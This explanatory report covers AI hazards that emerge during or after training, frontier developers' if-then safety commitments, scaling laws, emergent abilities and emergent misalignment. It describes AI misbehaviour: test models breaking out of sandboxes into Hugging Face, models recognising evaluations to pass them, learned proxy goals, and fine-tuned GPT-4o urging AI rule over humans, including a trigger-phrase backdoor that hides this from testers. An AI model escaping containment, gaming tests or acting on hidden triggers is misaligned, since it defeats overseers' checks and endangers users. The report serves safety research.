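# Hazards that appear only after an AI model is trained, and how safety commitments can handle them

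## How models are trained and how if-then commitments work

In August 2026, internal tests of Astra, a model still in development, led the AI company OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the top level in the company's safety rules. OpenAI had first published those rules in December 2023, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), well before any model came close to that level.

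Developers of the largest AI models often set safety rules before they build the models those rules will cover. The rules are usually if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to take a stated action if a model reaches a stated level of risk. A developer's safety framework is the published document that sets out these commitments and who decides on them. Examples are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. However, some dangerous properties of a model are not evident from the plan for building it and appear only during or after training, when the commitments have already been published.

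### The stages of training

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Before training, the weights are random, so the developer has a plan but nothing to test. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2025) lists what a company knows at that point, including the start and end dates, the amount of computation, the make-up of the data and the level of ability it expects. He wants companies to share these forecasts with governments. He acknowledges that the forecasts are inexact and that surprises happen mid-run, so he also asks companies to explain how they will monitor the run.

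Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each fragment that might come next. A training program then adjusts the weights so that the correct fragment gets a slightly higher probability next time. Nobody specifies which skills the model should acquire; it picks up some chemistry or programming because these help with prediction. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during pretraining and can test them before the run ends. Microsoft screens its models during pretraining, when pretraining ends and again before release, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of safety frameworks by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Early tests tend to underestimate what the model will eventually be able to do because, as METR notes, later fine-tuning, better prompts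 and software tools can all raise its performance substantially.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks. It includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL). Fine-tuning is further training on examples of the wanted behaviour. In RL, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of these tasks involve running code or using other software, so the model is already acting on computers during training.

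Developers can monitor for this during training, but doing so takes extra computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all RL training and evaluation that involves tools, for models above a certain level of ability. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every fragment of output and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which review the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Its earlier monitoring focused on the runs and internal uses the company considered riskiest and left out some training that used tools.

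Before a developer releases a model to the public, its own staff usually work with it. During this internal use, the model may have access to the internet and real company systems, and it may run for much longer than a typical test allows. Some behaviour appears only under these conditions. In July 2026, OpenAI described incidents with a model built for long tasks that led it to pause all internal use of the model. It rebuilt the safeguards and turned the failures it had seen into new tests, so that it could check the next model for them before staff used it.

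After a model is released, users whom the developer did not choose find new prompts and connect new tools, so what people can get the model to do may keep growing after its weights stop changing. OpenAI's framework therefore treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

The boundaries between stages are obvious places for safety checks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to each next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). During research, the company tests the barriers around the model. Before employees get it, the company tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether the monitors would catch it if it misbehaved. Before release,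 the company runs more safety tests and has outside parties test its most capable models and their protections against misuse.

### What can stay hidden until late

A model's capabilities (what it can do) can stay hidden. Passing a test is fairly good evidence that a model has an ability, provided it has not simply memorised similar problems from its training data. Failing is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the testers may have used a poor prompt or withheld a tool that an attacker would have. Developers try to avoid underestimating a model through elicitation, a deliberate effort to get its best performance. For example, they may fine-tune a copy for the task or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

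A model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do, is separate from its capability. A model may be able to deceive its users and almost never do it. Elicitation is little help in measuring propensity, because testers need to learn how the model behaves when nobody is pushing it, across situations they may not have imagined. Post-training also does much to shape these tendencies, so an early checkpoint is a poor guide to the finished model. A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists this problem as "eval-awareness". The company uses fixed tests for the risks it already knows about, and supplements them with monitoring during training and use and with audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

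Another hazard is what many copies of a model do together, or what a single copy does in a setting nobody tested. This belongs in a separate category, though it could be called propensity under unusual conditions, because examining one copy alone in the usual setting will not reveal it. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. The company now has teams of its models try to escape from those environments. This tests a group in a particular setting, and a developer has to think of the setting before it can build the test.

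### The four parts of an if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank. His worked example is a commitment about a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The commitment consists of a threshold, a test, safeguards, and a fallback in case the safeguards are not ready.

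The threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests defining "substantial" as more than 10%. The person he has in mind has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise.

Testing for this directly is out of the question because a success would be a real weapon. The ideal experiment would give such people the model and some basic equipment, give a control group only the equipment, and count who succeeded. Testers can approximate this with laboratory tasks that use a harmless substitute. They can also have a human expert play the part of the model over a chat channel, which shows where advice matters most. Most tests at the time were far simpler, such as written questions on biology and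 chemistry.

Answering questions is strictly easier than guiding a whole project, so a model that does badly on the simple question tests is unlikely to have crossed the threshold. A model that does well may or may not have crossed it, so the developer needs a harder test or has to act as though the threshold were close. Karnofsky recommends leaving a buffer, so that developers act when tests suggest the ability is near rather than waiting for proof that the model has it.

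A buffer also covers the time between tests. Under its policy at the end of 2025, Anthropic required a full new assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. It defined that as a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of the resources that go into training) or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation. The Korean company Naver aimed to test every three months, and sooner if performance had risen sixfold. A model can cross a threshold during intervals like these, and only the buffer guards against that.

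For a model that could act as a weapons adviser, Karnofsky proposes two safeguards. The developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined person from getting the dangerous advice. It must also store the weights securely enough that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

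If the developer cannot manage this, the fallback is not to deploy or even store the model until it can. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing development once there are warning signs. The fallback is the most important part of the commitment when a hazard shows up late, because good security takes a long time to build and the developer may have had no reason to start.

If-then commitments are appealing partly because people who expect dangerous abilities soon and people who never expect them can sign the same promise, since the sceptics have to do little beyond some testing. But Karnofsky acknowledges that a voluntary promise is unlikely to stop a company from pursuing a large commercial opportunity, and that a careful developer may lose ground to a careless one. He accepts that early commitments may need an escape clause for when a rival that has made no such promise is close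 to building a more capable model. In the long run, he thinks regulation has to take over.

### What developers have promised

Sixteen companies accepted this general scheme in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Under the text, reproduced in AGORA's archive as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agree to set thresholds for intolerable risk, check how close their models are to them, and explain how safeguards will keep the risk below them. In the extreme case they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promise to assess risks before release and, "as appropriate, before and during training", though "as appropriate" leaves much to each company's judgment. The commitments are voluntary, and each company had to fill in the details in its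 own framework.

By December 2025, twelve companies had published such a framework, and METR found nine elements that recur across them. All twelve frameworks cover safeguards for release, some form of accountability and a procedure for updating the framework. Eleven cover the security of the model's weights. Nine contain thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine specify when testing happens, and nine set conditions for halting release. Eight set conditions for halting development, and seven include an intention to elicit a model's full ability.

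The nine and the eight are not the same companies. Naver, Amazon and xAI have conditions only for halting release. The coding company Magic and the chipmaker NVIDIA have them only for development, and Cohere has neither. The other six have both. The conditions for halting development differ a good deal in strength:

| Developer | When it would halt development, as METR quotes its framework |
|---|---|
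| OpenAI | A model reaches the Critical level and OpenAI has not yet specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard |
| Anthropic | A model in pretraining matches one that needs a higher security standard, and that standard is not in place |
| Meta | The model would uniquely enable a scenario that could end in catastrophe, and Meta cannot reduce the risk |
| G42 | G42 cannot provide the level of security that the model requires |
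| Microsoft | Microsoft identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce |
| Magic | A model passes a set score on a coding benchmark before tests for dangerous abilities are ready, or in the worst case when a risk passes a "red line" |
| Google DeepMind | No flat promise to stop; DeepMind gives examples of when it would judge the risk of further development acceptable |
| NVIDIA | "When necessary" |

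Microsoft's condition does not name a hazard, so on a generous reading it would cover one that nobody had listed. Magic's condition is also unusual, because a missing test is a reason to stop. Most of the other conditions depend on a named threshold or a required level of security.

METR's count also shows only that a condition exists, and the frameworks keep changing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, including an earlier promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the updated frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who decides.

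### Promises about training and promises about release

OpenAI's framework distinguishes between training and release more clearly than most. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and suitable security while it develops one. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards against the associated risks during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Amazon, by contrast, commits not to deploy a model above its thresholds without adequate safeguards. It does test models during training, but METR found no condition under which a bad result would stop the training.

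A commitment that covers only a model's release misses the earlier period when many late hazards first appear. METR argued in a January 2025 post that models can be dangerous before public deployment, so testing before release is not an adequate way to manage the risk. Someone can steal an unreleased model's weights, staff can give the model access to company systems, and the model may run its own code during reinforcement learning. According to METR's comparison, developers may be able to detect and address some risks only during training, such as a model that only appears to share its developer's aims.

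OpenAI has since moved towards this view. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable in a given setting. OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration and says one difficulty is the complexity that emerges at each new level of ability.

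All of these promises share two limits, even when they are moved earlier. A developer can set a threshold only for a hazard that someone has thought of, and can test only a model that exists. Karnofsky concedes that risks nobody has thought of yet may prove more important than those in today's commitments. His partial answer is that some safeguards, especially strong security for the model weights, would probably help against those risks too. It is still unclear what a promise written in advance can require when a hazard appears halfway through training and no threshold describes it.

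## What can be predicted about a model before it is trained

Before a large training run, a developer can forecast fairly well how accurately the finished model will predict text. The developer fits a curve to the results of smaller models and extends it to the large one. It is much harder to predict from that forecast what the model will be able to do or will tend to do.

### Scaling laws

Researchers measure how well a model predicts text with a number called the loss. To calculate it, they take the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or a piece of one) in a body of text, given the tokens before it, and average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. In an example from *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), the model is given the words "I really like" and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. A perfect predictor would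 have a loss of 0. The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues described how loss depends on computing power in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models across a very wide range of sizes and found that loss falls as a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

Here L is the loss on text that the model did not see in training, and C is the compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. C₀ and α are constants fitted to smaller models. C₀ is the compute at which the formula gives a loss of 1, and α controls how fast the loss falls. Kaplan and colleagues found an α of about 0.05 when the model's size suited the compute available. Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of 11%. Later versions of the law add a constant floor, because no model could fully predict what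 comes next in a text.

Developers can forecast a large model's loss from smaller models accurately enough to use in planning. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate forecast of GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

The constants depend on the training data and model design, though, and both change. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on public data and designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data improved compute efficiency by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. The researchers scored the models on fairly easy tests instead of comparing losses, and the factors may differ for the largest models. Still, a developer can't predict from its compute budget alone how capable a model will be.

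We could not predict whether a model will have a particular ability even from a perfect forecast of its loss, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on some skill, and the model's probability for the right token in those places rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The model has now mostly acquired the skill, but its average loss has fallen by only ln(9)/10,000, or about 0.0002. That drop is too small to notice on a loss curve, and slightly better guesses at punctuation could produce the same one.

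OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's capabilities in advance but not others. It forecast the model's success on a set of short programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Another task, hindsight neglect, checks whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome. Models had been getting worse at this task as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### When loss itself left its trend

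In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss, which shows a sharp bend (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wants developers to compare their losses and use them in shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had one of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability given to the correct token therefore rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

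OpenAI measured all 13 models in the record on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the trend broke in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.70 to 0.68.

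A power law in compute gives no reason to expect such a bend. Under this formula, if compute grows by the same factor every year, loss falls by the same percentage every year, so each yearly drop is slightly smaller than the last.

That doesn't mean the power law failed. OpenAI plotted loss against date, and Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against compute. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had been unable to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and a backlog of computing power within a few months. gw treats this fairly ordinary explanation as the default but doesn't claim to know that it is right.

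*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That could distort the early part of the record, but it happened too soon to explain a break in February 2026. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is probably real.

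OpenAI may have foreseen the bend in the trend from its own small training runs. An outsider who extended the trend line from 2022 to 2025 would have expected the late-2026 models to arrive years later than they did. Even an outsider who knew the correct losses would not have known which abilities the models would have. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

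Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), lead author on the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning (RL). According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, and much of the gain came from RL.

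Models with downloadable weights allow a rough estimate of how much progress pretraining loss does not reflect. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Among those with equal pretraining loss, ability still rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

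Progress on pretraining loss and progress on measured ability have sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures of ability from around the time reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in those years; Mowshowitz sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In 2026 the reverse happened, with loss breaking its trend while two broad indices of ability did not. To explain the gap, METR's researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

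Pachocki's proposal amounts to an if-then commitment with loss as the threshold. As Kaplan describes it, developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. An advantage of this threshold is that nobody needs to name a hazard in advance. But Lorica notes Anthropic's worry that limiting pretraining would push developers to get more out of RL, which has its own alignment problems.

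### The dispute over emergent capabilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example is arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then accuracy rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 training operations, in a model with 13 billion weights.

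Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. More than 92% of the abilities that researchers had called emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing measures. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches the correct one, and the other only if the model ranks the correct multiple-choice option first. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers by how many tokens were wrong, the sudden jump became a steady improvement.

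If each token in a ten-token answer has the same chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is the chance for one token raised to the tenth power.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number right out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

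The average number of correct tokens rises steadily, while success on the whole answer starts near zero and then rises sharply. The jump looks even sharper in a short test. A model with a 0.6% success rate would get every question wrong on a 100-question test more than half the time, and the testers would probably conclude that it lacked the ability.

Wei and colleagues had warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress, so the disagreement was narrower than the titles suggest. The result is less reassuring for safety than it may sound, because an attack on a computer system does little damage if one essential step fails, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that tracks harm. A developer can get earlier warning by tracking the accuracy of each step, but it has to know which task to track and how many steps the task has. For even odds of success, each step must work 93%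 of the time in a ten-step task and 99.3% of the time in a hundred-step task.

Later work showed that scoring explains many of the jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous measures. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) explains why multiple-choice scores are so hard to forecast. The score depends on the probability a model gives to the right option and on how it divides the rest among the wrong options listed, and that division is difficult to predict.

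Researchers can test how predictable a model's abilities are by training it several times from different random starting weights, which are set by a number called the seed. Zhao and colleagues had already found that on many tasks, models of the same size either succeed reliably or fail entirely, depending on the seed, and that larger models succeed more often. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tracked this during training for models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. Some abilities appeared abruptly and at random, when a model learned which earlier tokens to attend to for the task.

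So the average over many runs can rise smoothly even though each run jumps. A developer of a very large model usually has only one run, so for abilities of this sort it could at most estimate in advance the probability that they will appear. However, the models in this experiment are tiny by current standards, and nobody has repeated it at the frontier, where ten full runs would be extremely expensive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) still describes it as uncertain how particular features of the data and training produce new abilities.

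### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Small models are most useful for forecasting a larger model's performance on a task when they sometimes succeed at it themselves. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming ability, which extrapolated across a thousandfold increase in compute, held for problems on which it could measure the success rates of several smaller models. On some tests, small models provide no such starting point because models score above chance only at large compute budgets (*Signal and Noise*, 2025).

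Charlie Snell and colleagues found a partial way around this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They fine-tuned small models on the task they wanted to forecast. Fine-tuned models begin to succeed at a smaller scale than models given only a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data lowers that scale further. The researchers varied the amount of data, fitted a curve to the change in scale, and used it to estimate the scale at which models would begin to succeed without fine-tuning. On standard language, mathematics and reasoning tests, they could in some cases predict whether models with up to four times the compute would have the ability.

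This fourfold range is short. It matches the increase in effective compute that triggered a full new assessment under Anthropic's policy at the end of 2025, so the method might at best predict across one such interval. It also requires someone to name the ability and collect training examples for it. That is feasible for a known threshold, such as a particular kind of hacking, but not for a hazard that nobody has listed.

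Another approach is to look inside the model while it trains. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction, the ability to predict that a token will be followed by the same token that followed it earlier in the text. A component that attends to the previous token has to form first. Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seeds, and used the time this component formed to forecast when induction would appear. Induction appeared across the runs in almost the same order as forecast, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The median warning came 975 training steps ahead, about 15% of the run. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

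Howe then tried to make the method fail. He built an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful even without induction, and trained ten models that could not develop induction. The simple rule gave a false alarm on all ten, while a stricter rule that combined signs of several parts of the mechanism gave none.

A warning that came 15% of a training run before an ability appeared would help a developer keep its safety commitments, since the developer could start work on safeguards or stop at the next checkpoint. But Howe limits his claim to small models and to named abilities whose internal precursors researchers already understand. Nobody has identified such a precursor for an ability like planning a long cyberattack.

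### Learned proxies

A forecast of a model's abilities doesn't predict what the model will use them for. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) shows, in a simple setting, how badly a model's use of its abilities can go wrong.

They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles and enemies, and tries to reach a coin. The game generates new levels automatically, so an agent can't simply memorise them. The researchers rewarded their agent for reaching the coin, which they always placed at the far right during training. Once the agent had become good at the game, they put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level.

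The agent had learned something close to "go right". In every training level, going right and getting the coin required the same moves and earned the same reward. RL adjusts a model according to its score, so training did not favor either rule. More training on the same kind of level would not have fixed the problem, and a test on new levels would not have revealed it as long as the coin stayed at the right-hand end. "Go right" is a learned proxy, a rule that matched the intended goal throughout training but not elsewhere.

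The researchers had specified the reward correctly, and during training the CoinRun agent did everything they wanted. So this differs from reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to require.

In another of their games, the agent earned its reward by opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers supplied plenty of them, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for, because collecting keys had become a goal rather than only a means to the reward.

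Putting the coin in a random place in even a small share of the training levels made the CoinRun failure much less common. This is an encouraging result, but the fix depends on someone noticing that the coin's position never varied. A language model's training contains far more such regularities, and most of them are harder to see. A small game-playing agent is also very different from a large language model, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often large models learn harmful proxies. It does show that an agent can score perfectly in training and still have learned the wrong goal. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour well outside the task. Bengio and colleagues mention models that learned to write insecure code and then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

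### What tests of a finished model can miss

Once the model exists, the developer can test it directly, and a clean result is stronger evidence when it comes from more tests. If a model behaves badly with probability p on each use, the chance of seeing nothing bad in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate still plausible after a clean result, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

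After 1,000 tests without a bad outcome, the 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.3%. If people then use the model a billion times, the test result is compatible with up to three million bad outcomes. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't establish that. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the developer would need about three billion tests without a bad outcome. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 tests would miss it about 90% of the time, and a billion uses would produce it around 100,000 times.

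In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues got more information from each test by estimating the probability that a query would lead to bad behaviour, instead of recording whether it did. Two queries may both produce harmless answers when tried once, even if one has a one-in-a-billion chance of going wrong and the other a one-in-a-thousand chance. The riskiest queries matter most, and they followed a regular pattern. After the researchers rescaled the probabilities, the share of queries above a given level of risk fell along a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale. They could extend this line to estimate how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set.

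The forecasts worked across up to three orders of magnitude for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions. Results from 1,000 queries might support a forecast for a million, which is far more than the rule of three allows but still a thousandth of a billion uses. The method also needs a specified behaviour to look for and test queries that resemble what real users will ask, and a determined attacker may ask something quite different.

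The rule of three assumes that tests resemble real use, and a model that recognises tests violates that assumption. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that it had become more common for models to tell tests apart from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, and concluded that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 92%, and models have improved a good deal since.

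Suppose a model recognises 900 of 1,000 tests and behaves well in those only because it recognises them. Only the other 100 show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. The upper bound is then 3/100, or 3%, ten times the 0.3% the developer would calculate from all 1,000. If the developer ran more tests of the same kind, only those the model failed to recognise would help.

People can also discover a model's abilities later, without any change to its weights. In 2022, Google researchers found that PaLM solved about 18% of a set of school mathematics problems with ordinary prompts, and about 57% when the examples in the prompt showed worked reasoning. Repeated attempts can reveal abilities too. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, and cites some evidence that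 the share of problems solved at least once grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts. An attacker who can check whether an attempt has worked needs only one success, so a test that allows a single try may understate the danger.

Tom Davidson and colleagues compared many such improvements, including better prompts, tools and fine-tuning, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). For most of the methods they surveyed, achieving the same gain through extra training would have taken more than five times as much compute, and for some it would have taken more than twenty times as much. A single new technique could therefore take a finished model beyond the fourfold range over which Snell and colleagues could forecast its abilities.

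## Emergent misalignment: harmful behaviour from training that did not ask for it

A small amount of further training can change a finished model's tendencies as well as its abilities. Developers and their customers often fine-tune models, usually for a narrow purpose such as answering questions about one company's products. In February 2025, researchers reported that one narrow kind of fine-tuning had led a model to give malicious advice and express hostility to humans on subjects that the new training data did not cover. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

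### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and a later version appeared in the journal *Nature*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, on 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a Python program, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The examples contained no opinions about people, AI or ethics.

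The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers. On eight questions, the fine-tuned model gave a misaligned answer about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. In some of these answers, the fine-tuned model said AI should rule over humans, and in others it encouraged the user to do something dangerous or illegal.

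Betley and colleagues had picked those eight questions because the answers were interesting, so 20% is a high estimate. The rate was 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out. At that rate, a tester who asked ten questions would have had a 54% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

To find out what caused the change, Betley and colleagues trained other copies of the model on different data:

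| Fine-tuning data | Possible cause it tests | Misaligned answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, with the hole not mentioned | The main experiment | About 20% on the eight selected questions |
| Secure code | Any fine-tuning on code | Almost none |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a class on computer security | The flawed code itself | Almost none |
| Mostly harmless chats, plus some harmful requests that the assistant grants | Weaker refusals | Far fewer than after insecure code, though the model granted more harmful requests |

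The security-class data is the most informative control because the assistant writes the same kind of flawed code in both datasets, and only the reason differs. So the model apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly insert a security flaw into a stranger's program.

In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost never otherwise, so testers who didn't know the phrase would have passed the model.

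Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed researchers a long list of possible experimental outcomes, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how expected each one was. The respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the admiration for Nazi leaders. This was an informal poll, not a forecast made years ahead, but it avoids the problem of people finding a result obvious once they know it. If specialists were surprised by the outcome even when it was described to them, someone drafting a safety framework in 2023 is unlikely to have thought to include it.

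By 2023, though, researchers had shown that fine-tuning on harmless examples could weaken a model's refusals. A developer could therefore have promised to repeat its safety tests after every fine-tuning run, without predicting what they would find.

### How widespread the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 sentence openings as prompts instead of the original eight prompts. When the opening was about being betrayed by a friend, a model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described violent revenge. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as emergently misaligned only if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version, because any fine-tuning may degrade behaviour a little.

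GPT-4o showed the effect again. Only two of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and both were very large, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights. Three more showed it in one of the two runs. Across all 13 models, size and severity had a correlation of 0.67. A developer that first tested its fine-tuning data on a small model could therefore have seen no effect and wrongly expected the same from a large one.

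The subject of the data also matters. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned by the same measure. This is less surprising, because bad advice about patients' safety is much closer to the test questions than bad code is.

Whether fine-tuning produces broad misalignment can depend even on the settings of the fine-tuning method. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In tests on the Qwen2.5 models, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes broad misalignment falling almost to zero as the rank rose from 1 to 64. Over the same range, the model got better at writing insecure code, the task it was being trained on. So even someone who knew about the effect and had the whole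 training plan could not have predicted with confidence whether a particular run would produce it.

### Characters learned in pretraining

The best-supported explanation comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). They first showed that insecure code is only one of many triggers. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and personal finance, and paired them with wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on any of these sets made it misaligned, slightly more so when the errors were subtle than when they were absurd. A model trained on bad car advice suggested serious crimes to a user who needed money quickly.

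The researchers then looked inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features, many of which a person can interpret. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, and artificially turned each one up or down to see how the model's answers changed.

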